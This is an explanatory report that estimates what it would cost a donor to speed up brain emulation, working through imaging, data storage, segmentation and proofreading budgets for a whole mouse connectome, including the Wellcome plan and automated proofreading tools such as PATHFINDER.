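# What it would cost a donor to speed up brain emulation

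## What a brain emulation program has to pay for

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity and behaviour of a brain from data on its neurons and the wiring between them. The idea took its modern form in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap. Since then neuroscientists have mapped the complete wiring of several worms and two adult fruit flies, and built rough working models of both animals. Specialists do not yet accept any model as a faithful copy of a brain. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that a fruit fly emulation might take three to eight years and a human one probably a few decades.

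Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and that including neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software would probably not bring the total above 5,000. They say such numbers are hard to pin down.

Some people who worry about advanced AI want brain emulation to progress faster. Some hope it will lead to AI systems that share the human brain's architecture and might therefore be easier to align with human values. Others want only the brain maps, to learn how brains produce human motives and build something similar into machines. Whether a donor should fund this work depends partly on its cost, which depends on what a program has to buy.

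### Why a wiring diagram is not an emulation

A connectome, one input to an emulation, is a map of all the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and of the synapses, the junctions through which they signal to one another. Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means available, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which can write in the person's style but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either hold the trace of the memory or report that there was none.

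*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same work (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists the minimum requirements for a brain emulation. The model must cover nearly all the neurons, use an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish cell types, represent each neuron by at least a simple spiking unit, and run on the timescale of the spikes. A connectome supplies the map of synapses and some evidence about cell types, but it does not show how strongly a given synapse acts or how readily a given neuron fires. Those properties depend on receptors, ion channels and chemical transmitters, which electron microscopes mostly fail to show. A connectome also records the brain at a single moment, and brains change with experience.

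A wiring diagram has not been enough to emulate even the worm *C. elegans*. The connectome of its 300 or so neurons was published in 1986, but digital worms still manage only a few simple movements. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers switched on neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

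### The stages of a program

Researchers have to record brain activity first, while the animal is alive, because every later stage needs a dead brain. They usually use calcium imaging: they engineer an animal whose neurons glow when active, and film them through a microscope. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion to the report by its project lead, estimates that an hour of recorded activity costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, mostly for equipment and development. Even the best recordings cover only about 80% of the neurons of a larval zebrafish, about half of a worm's, and 1 to 2% of a mouse's. Most run at 30 frames a second or fewer, too slow to detect many individual spikes.

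The next expense is tissue preparation. For electron microscopy (EM), which images very thin slices with electrons, technicians fix the brain chemically, soak it in heavy metals that darken the cell membranes, set it in resin and slice it with a diamond knife. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018), in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, cut one fly brain into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculate that one automated slicing machine would need 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain at the rate its developers published, though a wider knife would shorten this a good deal. The main alternative, expansion microscopy (ExM), swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. It needs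 far fewer cuts, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to slice the swollen gel.

The slices must then be imaged. Zheng and colleagues built custom microscopes that photographed a whole slice of fly brain in less than seven minutes, so the scanning alone takes about a month of continuous running. Changing samples roughly halved the effective speed. The team lost only 12 slices and collected 21 million camera images, or 106 terabytes of data.

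A voxel is the smallest cube of tissue that a scan records. Voxels have to measure roughly 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, because the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide and the thinnest nerve fibres are only tens of nanometres across. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10<sup>15</sup> voxels, which take up a petabyte at one byte each. A scan of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would therefore take up half an exabyte, and a scan of a human brain about 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes.

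Small changes in these assumptions change the totals a lot. The original report gives one exabyte for the mouse at 10 nanometres, and the web edition gives half that, probably because it allows one byte per voxel instead of two. Collins and colleagues use 18-nanometre voxels and get 86 petabytes, almost six times less than the web edition.

In the next stage, alignment, software stitches the photographs together and lines up each slice with its neighbours. A segmentation program then divides the aligned volume into separate neurons by following each one from slice to slice. Segmenting large brains used to take too much processing power to be feasible. According to Schons, a thousand graphics processors (GPUs) would have needed 226 years to process a mouse brain scan in 2022, and better algorithms and chips have cut that to one or two years.

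Segmentation programs still make mistakes, breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two into one. Finding and correcting these errors is called proofreading, and so far people have done most of it by hand. Schons gives a proofreading time of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron, which is why proofreading dominates the traditional budgets.

A finished connectome then goes to the modellers, who have to set every digital neuron's firing thresholds, delays and synapse strengths. They adjust these parameters until the model reproduces the recordings made at the start. A detailed model of a single neuron can have 50,000 free parameters, so a fly brain at that level of detail would have about 7 billion. Existing recordings contain far too little data to determine them, and very different values can fit the same data equally well. The program also needs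 a simulated body and surroundings, since a brain without senses or muscles has no behaviour to check.

The last expense is running the model. The web edition estimates that a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 petaflops (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second). The original report gave the same memory but only about 0.1 petaflops, so the estimate of processing speed is uncertain by a factor of 50 or more. For a human brain, the web edition gives 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10,000 petaflops. Both editions name memory and the links between chips as the bottlenecks. A Chinese team ran a much simplified model of all 86 billion human neurons on 14,012 GPUs. It took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity, and moving data between the chips limited its speed. For a fly, hardware costs almost nothing compared with the laboratory work.

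### How big the brains are

Imaging and storage costs grow with the volume of tissue, while proofreading and modelling costs depend more on the number of neurons and how far each one branches.

| Brain | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Tissue per neuron (µm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 0.0175 | about 125 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 | about 7,100 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.2 million | about 14,000 |

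The last column is calculated from the other two. A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and each mouse neuron takes up nearly 60 times as much tissue on average. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume.

The fly row is less certain than it looks. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports a direct cell count of about 199,000 neurons. The 140,000 figure comes from the connectomes and is better for costing, since those are the neurons people reconstructed and paid for.

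The fly brain's volume is the bigger problem. Collins and colleagues use 0.0175 cubic millimetres, which makes the mouse brain about 28,600 times larger. Other estimates put the ratio near 6,500. These probably go back to Zheng and colleagues, who give the fly brain about 0.08 cubic millimetres, for a ratio of 6,250. That volume is too large for the tissue they scanned, which fits in a box of about 750 by 350 by 250 micrometres, or 0.066 cubic millimetres. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* puts the brain at about a third of that box, or 0.022 cubic millimetres, which gives a ratio of about 23,000.

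So 28,600 is much better than the other figure, though it may be somewhat high. Zanichelli and colleagues put the fly brain at about 0.04 cubic millimetres, which would make the ratio 12,500, and the web edition gives the mouse only 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. The choice of ratio matters when scaling a fly project up to a mouse. If one microscope scans a fly brain in a month, it would need about 2,400 years for a mouse at 28,600 and about 540 at the lower of the original two figures. Estimates that start from the mouse brain's volume of 500 cubic millimetres avoid having to choose a ratio.

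### The units of cost

Planners count imaging effort in scope-years. A scope-year is one microscope running for one year, so 200 scope-years could mean 200 microscopes for one year or 40 for five years.

The fastest electron microscopes that Collins and colleagues consider are four modified machines at Princeton. Their builders projected that the four together could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days, including idle time. At that rate, a cubic millimetre takes 148 microscope-days and a mouse brain takes 74,000, or about 200 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues give 139.6, about 30% too low, because they make two errors in their supplement that partly cancel. They divide the 37 days by the four microscopes instead of multiplying, then treat the result, about 0.3 months per cubic millimetre, as a speed of 0.3 cubic millimetres per month. The corrected figure is still far below the 1,500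 microscope-years that a mouse brain would need on the six-microscope system another group described in 2020, which took six months to image one cubic millimetre.

Cost per neuron is the whole expense of a connectome, from tissue preparation to proofreading, divided by the number of neurons that pass the final check. It is useful for comparing projects of different sizes. Each dollar per neuron adds $70 million to the price of a mouse connectome and $86 billion to that of a human one. A figure from a fly or a fish does not carry over to a mouse, whose neurons are larger and more branched; Schons gives about $100 per neuron for larval zebrafish and about $1,000 for rodents. Cost per neuron also leaves out the recordings, model fitting and computers that an emulation needs in addition to a connectome.

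A program also pays much more for its first brain than for its tenth. The cost of the first brain includes the microscopes, the software and the years of development. The marginal cost is the price of one more brain on the same equipment, which is mostly labour, materials, storage and computing. Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost $200 to $300 million, if automated proofreading works, and each one after that to cost $50 to $75 million. A single quoted price for "a mouse connectome" may be either of these, or an average over several brains that nobody has yet agreed to fund.

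## The electron microscopy budget for a whole mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published the best-known budget for a mouse connectome, as part of a plan for mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes. Supporters of cheaper methods still measure their savings against it. Proofreading would cost $7 to $21 billion. The earlier steps, which depend on chemistry, microscopes and computing, would cost roughly $1 billion.

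### From a brain to a stack of images

Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, mainly osmium. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (2024), from a group at Princeton, describes a typical recipe. The group kept a mouse brain in fixative for 36 hours and cut it into slabs 300 micrometres thick. They then soaked blocks from the slabs for three hours in osmium, 50 minutes in a chemical that helps more osmium attach, another three hours in osmium, a night in a uranium salt and two hours in lead.

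The group used thin slabs because the chemicals penetrate poorly. Xiaotang Lu compared the main staining protocols at workshops held by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, recorded in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Brain Connectivity Workshop Series* (2021). The most widely used one, ROTO, gives the best contrast, but beyond 200 micrometres the stain turns light and muddy. A variant called ORTO reaches deeper but tends to crack large blocks. Another, BROPA, can stain a whole mouse brain, though with weaker contrast, and Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, said its quality falls sharply in deep tissue. Lu was developing a replacement that she had optimised for newborn mouse brains and was scaling up to adult ones. She, Hayworth and the session's two other speakers all thought that preparing a whole mouse brain would probably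 be feasible.

Hayworth wanted a fallback in case whole-brain staining failed. Technicians would cut the fixed brain into slabs a millimetre thick and stain each one separately, and software would join the images. Ordinary blades tear the cut surfaces, perhaps badly enough that nobody could match nerve fibres across the cut, so he proposed a vibrating blade made from a diamond wafer 20 micrometres thick.

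Microscopists photograph the stained tissue with either a transmission electron microscope (TEM) or a scanning electron microscope (SEM). A TEM sends electrons through a slice about 40 nanometres thick. An SEM sweeps a beam over the surface and collects the electrons that come back, and a multibeam SEM does this with dozens of beams at once. Some groups cut slices of 100 to 1,000 nanometres for the SEM, photograph the surface, shave off a few nanometres with an ion beam and photograph again. Thicker slices are easier to handle, and shaving gives finer steps in depth. But shaving destroys the tissue, so microscopists can't go back and rephotograph a blurred patch as they can with TEM slices.

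Slices can also go missing. A mouse brain reshaped into a cube would measure about 8 millimetres on a side and yield 200,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. Zheng and colleagues lost 12 of their 7,062 fly slices, and at the same rate a mouse project would lose about 340. Scattered losses probably do little harm, but losing several neighbouring slices is worse because a thin fibre can turn or branch inside the gap.

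A mouse project would also need software to check its slices. *Evaluating the Quality of Serial EM Sections with Deep Learning* describes 2,500 image patches, chosen to include good and bad ones, for training a program to grade image quality. The patches came from 1,500 slices of mouse brain, imaged as 3.7 trillion voxels. At the stated slice thickness and pixel size, the imaged volume is about 0.0024 cubic millimetres, or 1/200,000 of the brain.

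Once the images exist, software has to line them up, and any tissue lost between blocks leaves a seam. Google and Janelia finished a map of a male fruit fly's brain in September 2026. They used a generative model to fill in the tissue at each seam so that later programs can ignore the join, as Michał Januszewski of Google Research explained in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. The filled-in tissue is a guess, however, and a mouse's long fibres would have to cross many more seams than a fly's.

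### The Wellcome budget, line by line

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* sets the goal of a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years and estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. The table combines the plan's costs as relayed in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) and Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024). Andrew Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops a rival method based on expansion microscopy.

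| Stage | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging on about 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | $800 million ($400 million a year) | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |
| Sum of the three | $8–22 billion | 14–22 years end to end |

Payne's proofreading figures conflict. He gives a total of $7 to $21 billion, but also $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, which would be $14 to $30 billion. The lower range is probably right. Schons also gives it, and with Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years it comes to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, a believable cost for skilled staff. Spread over 7 to 15 years, it averages $1 to $1.4 billion a year, so the $2 billion may be a peak year or a mistake. Payne also writes that proofreading makes up more than 95% of the cost, but with the lower range it makes up 86 to 95%.

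Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives a rounded budget of $10 billion, near the bottom of the cost range, and a timeline of about 15 years.

The stages would take 14 to 22 years if done one after another, but Schons reports that the plan allows up to 17. The figures agree if about five years of work overlap, which seems reasonable because segmentation can begin on the first finished slabs while the microscopes are still running. Wellcome has a shorter goal of 10 to 15 years, and says the project will work only if manual proofreading is reduced. John Ngai of the NIH gave a similar estimate two years earlier in a Simons Foundation article (2021). He guessed that the technology would need at least five more years before construction of a map could start, and thought that with the tools of 2021, scientists could "grind through" a mouse brain in a decade or two.

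The $800 million for alignment and segmentation now looks much too high. Schons now expects segmentation to take one or two years on a thousand GPUs, which would cost $18 to $35 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Payne claims that efficient segmentation methods cost 10 to 100 times less than Wellcome assumed, or $8 to $80 million. Alignment and the engineers' salaries would add to this, but $80 million in total, a tenth of the original budget, seems a fair allowance.

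The cost of storage is harder to reduce. Schons estimates that the scan in the Wellcome plan would take up about 500 petabytes, the size of a 10-nanometre scan at one byte per voxel. Payne, citing Wellcome, writes that keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Neither makes clear whether the three stages in the table already include storage. At a cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 500 petabytes costs $10 million a month, so $1 billion would pay for about eight years, roughly as long as the proofreaders would need the images.

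The projects that have scanned mammalian tissue produced more data per cubic millimetre than Wellcome's figure implies. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex published in 2025 takes up 1.6 petabytes, and at that rate a whole brain would take up 800 petabytes. Abbott, Bock and colleagues (2020) expected about one exabyte (1,000 petabytes) in *The Mind of a Mouse*. Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at the same size (their voxel count of 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> must be a misprint for 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>), and at 64 petabytes for 25-nanometre voxels. If the cost of storage grows in proportion, storing 800 to 1,000 petabytes for the same eight years would cost $1.6 to $2 billion.

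The cheapest remedy is to store less data. Payne wants software to process the images as they arrive and keep only a compressed version. The NIH workshops reached much the same view, noting that a finished segmentation can be far smaller than the raw scan. But once the raw images are deleted, nobody can run a better segmentation program on them later, which is a substantial loss for a project that depends on software improving during its lifetime.

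### How long the imaging takes

A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> voxels at 10 nanometres. A microscope that records 200 million voxels a second would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years, to scan it. Wellcome's 20 microscopes running for five years provide 100 years of microscope time, so the scan fits the plan at this speed if the machines record for about four-fifths of that time.

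Planners can change the estimate most easily by choosing a different voxel size. The table uses a fixed imaging speed of 200 million voxels a second and one byte per voxel.

| Voxel size (nm) | Voxels in a mouse brain | Raw data | Scope-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 40 | 7.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 780 PB | 124 |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 500 PB | 79 |
| 18 × 18 × 18 | 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 86 PB | 14 |
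| 25 × 25 × 25 | 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 32 PB | 5 |

The first row is the compromise that the NIH workshops suggested as a starting point, with sharp images and thick slices. Moving from 10-nanometre to 25-nanometre voxels would cut imaging and storage sixteenfold, but segmentation programs would lose track of more neurons. Wei-Chung Allen Lee, who builds automated TEM systems, told the workshops that a map of chemical synapses needs a resolution of 4 to 10 nanometres. The coarser voxels would take $190 to $280 million off Wellcome's figure for imaging, but a rise of about 4% in the proofreading bill would cancel that saving.

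Speed is much less certain. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) lists prices and speeds for each kind of microscope. Many of these figures came from scientists in the field, and they are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. For a mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometres, they give the following estimates.

| Microscope | Price each | Voxels per hour | Scope-years | Cost at the listed hourly rate |
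|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam SEM | $0.5 million | 10<sup>10</sup> | 5,700 | $5 billion |
| Multibeam SEM | $7–10 million | 10<sup>11</sup> | 570 | $2.9 billion |
| Beam-deflection TEM | $0.5 million | 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 71 | $78 million |

The speed in the multibeam row is probably too low. The same source lists 10<sup>9</sup> voxels per dollar for these machines, which at $575 an hour implies nearly six times the listed speed. At that speed, a mouse brain takes about 100 scope-years and costs $500 million. A Harvard-led project also suggests a higher speed. Its team is scanning mouse brain tissue with two 91-beam machines, according to BioTechniques' *Mapping the brain*, and Drug Target Review's *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning* puts the project's output at 50 terabytes a day. If the machines split that equally at one byte per voxel, each records about 290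 million voxels a second, and a mouse brain would take 55 scope-years.

The beam-deflection row is probably too optimistic. It covers the Princeton machines, which move the electron beam from one field of view to the next so that the slice has to move less often. Their builders' own projection implies about 200 scope-years, which would cost about $220 million at $125 an hour. A TEM also cannot record 10-nanometre depth steps from a single picture of a 40-nanometre slice, so the 4 × 4 × 40 nanometre voxel suits it better. Imaging at that voxel size would take 111 scope-years even at the headline speed.

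These corrections bring the imaging costs of the two kinds of microscope much closer together, at roughly $200 to $500 million. Wellcome's estimate of $200 to $300 million falls in the lower half of that range. The split between equipment and running costs differs, though. Twenty multibeam machines cost $140 to $200 million, or about half to all of Wellcome's estimate, before any running costs. Forty Princeton-style TEMs, enough to finish 200 scope-years in five years, cost only $20 million, and nearly all the rest would go on staff, maintenance and tape. A donor who can afford only a few machines, or who wants several laboratories to take part, gets far more from TEM. In 2021, before the Princeton group published its faster design, Davi Bock of the University of Vermont told the NIH workshops that TEM was ten times cheaper than multibeam SEM and about three times slower.

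Staining quality matters as much as the choice of microscope. Heavily stained tissue gives off a stronger signal, so the beam can spend less time on each point. Hayworth estimated that multibeam SEMs combined with ion-beam shaving would need 100 microscopes for five years with typical staining (500 scope-years), but only 10 with the best staining anyone had achieved (50 scope-years). Wellcome's figure of 100 scope-years therefore assumes near-best staining throughout a whole brain. As of 2021, technicians had achieved that quality only in slabs less than a millimetre thick and could not easily reproduce it. With typical staining, the microscopes alone would cost $700 million to $1 billion. Work on staining chemistry costs very little by comparison, so it is one of the better places to spend money early.

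Software may also reduce the imaging time. *ZoomSEM* (2026) describes a network that sharpens coarse scans. Scanning at one-sixteenth of the resolution in each direction cuts the number of points 256-fold, which makes imaging nearly 30 times faster after overheads. A single-beam SEM costing a few hundred thousand dollars could then match the speed of a multibeam machine costing several million. A 30-fold gain would cut the single-beam SEM's time in the table above from 5,700 scope-years to 190.

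*ZoomSEM* reports that the sharpened images match real high-resolution scans, down to synapses and the vesicles inside them. Following neurons through hundreds of thousands of such images with no extra errors is a harder test. In 2021, Si Chen, an X-ray microscopist at Argonne National Laboratory, warned the NIH workshops about this kind of method. She thought a two- to fourfold gain in resolution was straightforward but an eightfold gain was difficult, because the software may draw features that were never there. *ZoomSEM* reports a sixteenfold gain. The method also doesn't reduce the amount of slicing, since every slice still has to go under the microscope.

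### What laboratories have mapped so far

Mouse brains have been scanned whole at low resolution, which some online discussions of brain emulation treat as the finished job. *Synchrotron Radiation‐Based Tomography of an Entire Mouse Brain with Sub‐Micron Voxels* describes an X-ray scan of one mouse brain, including the cerebellum but not the olfactory bulbs. The scan contains 3.3 trillion voxels and takes up 6.6 terabytes. Each voxel is about 650 nanometres wide and holds as much tissue as 275,000 voxels of the size a connectome needs, so synapses and thin fibres are not visible. Light microscopes can also image a whole mouse brain, and one system that Elizabeth Hillman described at the NIH workshops does it in about half an hour. They have the same limit unless someone first expands the tissue.

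Collins and colleagues found that electron microscopy at the resolution a connectome needs had succeeded only on volumes up to about one cubic millimetre. Google and Harvard mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2021. The best-studied mammalian sample is the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that the MICrONS project published in April 2025. The team recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched films, then cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices. According to Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, more than 150 neuroscientists worked on the project for seven years and found 523 million synapses among some 200,000 cells. The sample is a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, and Schons wrote in 2026 that proofreading was still under way.

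The next step up is about ten times larger. In 2023 the NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million program of 11 projects. *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) describes the Harvard-led project, which has $33 million over five years to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of the hippocampal formation, a region involved in memory. That is 2 to 3% of the mouse brain, and the team expects 25 petabytes of data. The NIH money does not pay for Google's share of the work.

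This project is the best available check on the Wellcome plan, though a rough one. Its budget is $2.2 to $3.3 million per cubic millimetre, or $1.1 to $1.7 billion for a whole brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Repeating the work should cost less, because much of the money pays for developing methods, but Google's unpaid contribution would add to the cost. At 50 terabytes a day, the project's two microscopes would collect its 25 petabytes in about 500 days. That implies 90 to 140 scope-years for a whole brain, which is consistent with Wellcome's 100. The figure would be 330 to 500 if the microscopes ran for the full five years, but they will probably run for much less. To scan a whole brain in five years, a similar team would have to collect about 270 terabytes a day, more than five times the project's rate of 50.

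The largest brain mapped whole with electron microscopes is still a fruit fly's. The male fly map took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, and its makers hope eventually to use the same software on mice. Funders are also supporting intermediate steps. Wellcome followed its report with a 2024 award to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge for a project that begins with smaller vertebrates and aims at the mouse. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan by Bock, whose laboratory scanned the first fly brain, to give many more biologists access to fast electron microscopy.

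According to Schons, the NIH program is due to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. On Wellcome's figures, a scan started in 2033 would finish in 2038, with most of the proofreading still to do.

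## Proofreading, the largest item in the budget

Proofreading makes up 86 to 95% of Wellcome's published budget, and would make up 95 to 99% if segmentation cost $80 million instead of $800 million. The price of a mouse connectome therefore depends mostly on how many mistakes the segmentation software makes and how long a person takes to fix each one.

### Splits and merges

Splits, which leave one neuron in pieces, often happen where a thin fibre fades from view or a slice is missing. Merges, which join two neurons, often happen where their membranes touch and the stain between them is weak.

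A split hides whatever lies beyond the break, which may be a few synapses near the tip of a fibre but can be a whole branch near the cell body. A merge usually does more damage. Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, counted about one excitatory synapse per cubic micrometre in a mouse's hippocampus. The mouse brain has about 7,100 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, so at that density an average neuron would receive about 7,000 synapses and make as many. When the software merges two such neurons, the map shows one cell with 14,000 inputs and 14,000 outputs. Signals that reach either neuron then seem to leave through the other's axon (its output fibre) as well, which adds about 100 million false two-step routes to the map (2 × 7,000 × 7,000).

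Merges also chain. If the software joins neuron A to B and B to C, all three become one object. Park and colleagues therefore tuned their software to err on the side of splits, which are easier to repair.

In the MICrONS project on mouse visual cortex, many proofreaders could edit one shared segmentation at the same time. They repaired splits by attaching the missing piece and merges by cutting away the part that belonged to another cell. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 edits by September 2024. Park and colleagues count about 1,500 proofread cells in that release, which would be roughly 700 edits per cell, though the true figure is somewhat lower because some edits went to other cells. If a complex mouse neuron takes 40 hours to proofread, as Schons estimates, a proofreader spends about three and a half minutes on each edit at 700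 edits per cell.

Even this covered only part of the sample. The team had lost enough slices that it had to reconstruct the tissue in separate blocks, and it proofread only one of them.

### What the labour comes to

Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years comes to 200 million hours at 2,000 working hours a year, or 2.9 hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. The cost of $7 to $21 billion is $100 to $300 per neuron.

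At 40 hours per neuron and the same $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, proofreading would take 2.8 billion hours and cost $98 to $294 billion. These totals are probably much too high, because the 40 hours apply to large, heavily branched cells, and a mouse brain also contains tens of millions of small ones. Still, Wellcome's average of 2.9 hours already depends on most neurons being far easier to proofread than those done so far.

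Counting errors gives another estimate. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* describes a block of mouse hippocampus measuring 1 × 1 × 0.092 millimetres, imaged with a beam-deflection TEM. On long axons, the researchers' software traced an average of 108 micrometres between errors. According to the Wellcome plan, as quoted by Asimov Press, a mouse brain has over 10,000 times as much wiring as a fly's, which has about 150 metres. That makes at least 1,500 kilometres, which at that rate would contain about 14 billion errors.

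Wellcome's 200 million hours would allow 52 seconds for each error. At three and a half minutes each, the work would take about 800 million hours and cost $28 to $85 billion. There may be far fewer errors, since this error rate comes from the long axons of one region and software follows thick fibres more easily. Missing slices make splits more likely, and the hippocampus block was missing 39 of its 2,048 slices, including five in a row. At that rate, a mouse brain would lose about 3,800 of its 200,000 slices, 11 times as many as at the fly project's loss rate.

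The fly's is the only adult brain that can be used to check the hourly cost of proofreading, and the figures for it disagree. Asimov Press says the fly connectome cost more than $40 million, about 95% of it for proofreading. Schons's figure of 20 to 30 minutes per neuron works out to only 23 to 35 person-years for the whole fly, which would put each person-year at more than a million dollars. The 95% probably includes years of software development and management. A mouse project would also have these costs, but they should not grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

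Finding the staff would also be hard. Spreading 100,000 person-years over 7 to 15 years would take 6,700 to 14,300 full-time proofreaders, more than the about 5,000 people who work in brain emulation and all neighbouring fields. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres to image a mouse brain but thinks many more could share the later software stages. Proofreading needs only a computer and training, so a project could hire wherever wages are lowest. At $20,000 per person-year, the bill would fall to $2 billion, still several times the cost of the imaging.

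### Software that corrects segmentation errors

Most automated correction finds wrongly assembled neurons by their unusual shapes. A merged neuron, for example, may have two cell bodies or an axon that turns back at a sharp angle. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that uses the three-dimensional shapes of neurons in cubic-millimetre scans, but notes that large connectomes still need proofreading after automated segmentation.

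*Autoproof* (2025) describes a model that proposes merges, which repair splits, and tests it on a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. The model uses the images, the segmentation, the shapes of the fragments and the positions of synapses. In one proofreading task, it let proofreaders make 90% of the correct merges with 20% of the effort and no new errors. The developers then ran it on a million unexamined fragments not yet assigned to any neuron. It proposed about 200,000 merges that were accurate enough to accept without human review. These added 2.4 million receiving sites at synapses, about 12 per merged fragment, and raised the completeness of the wiring map by 1.3 percentage points.

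PATHFINDER, which Google and Janelia researchers released in May 2025, could bring a much larger saving. It divides the images into fragments, lists the ways in which the fragments might fit together, and scores each possible neuron by how realistic its shape is. According to Schons, it learned to do this from thousands of neurons that people had already checked. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested it on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They estimate that proofreaders could work through a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

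Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. This is almost certainly how fast a person can check the software's output, not how fast the software runs, because 67,200 is exactly 84 × 800, and 800 cubic micrometres an hour would be the earlier estimate for manual work. The figure would also be believable as a processing speed, since a thousand GPUs each working at that rate would finish a mouse brain in ten months, not far from Schons's one to two years for segmentation. But then the exact match with the 84-fold gain would be a coincidence.

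If the human rate is 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres (5 × 10<sup>11</sup> cubic micrometres) would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. The table compares this with the other estimates, assuming throughout that a person-year is 2,000 hours and costs $70,000 to $210,000.

| Basis of the estimate | Time per neuron | Person-years | Cost |
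|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours for every neuron (Schons) | 40 hours | 1.4 million | $98–294 billion |
| 800 µm³ an hour, without PATHFINDER | 8.9 hours | 310,000 | $22–66 billion |
| Wellcome | 2.9 hours | 100,000 | $7–21 billion |
| 67,200 µm³ an hour, with PATHFINDER | 6 minutes | 3,700 | $260–780 million |

The second row shows that PATHFINDER measures its 84-fold gain against a baseline three times as expensive as Wellcome's. Against Wellcome's baseline, the gain is about 27-fold. Dividing Wellcome's $7 to $21 billion by 84 would give $83 to $250 million, but this mixes the two baselines and probably underestimates the cost of proofreading.

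Even $260 to $780 million is an optimistic estimate. The 84-fold gain is an upper limit, and it compares PATHFINDER with earlier estimates rather than with a second team doing the same work by hand. The test covered axons in one block of cortex, and other regions may be harder. The images also came from a multibeam SEM with ion-beam shaving, so the depth steps were finer than a TEM's. Forty TEMs would cost over $100 million less than 20 multibeam machines, but if their images doubled the number of errors left after PATHFINDER, proofreading would cost another $260 to $780 million. Before a funder chooses a microscope, someone should run PATHFINDER on tissue imaged with each.

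With imaging at $200 to $300 million and segmentation at about $80 million, PATHFINDER would bring the total cost to between $0.5 and $1.2 billion, not counting storage. That is at least a tenfold saving, but proofreading would still account for 40 to 75% of the total. Schons writes that many experts expect to "solve" proofreading soon, and he assumes they will when he prices a first mouse connectome at $200 to $300 million. To get proofreading below $50 million, the software would have to make proofreaders another 5 to 16 times faster.

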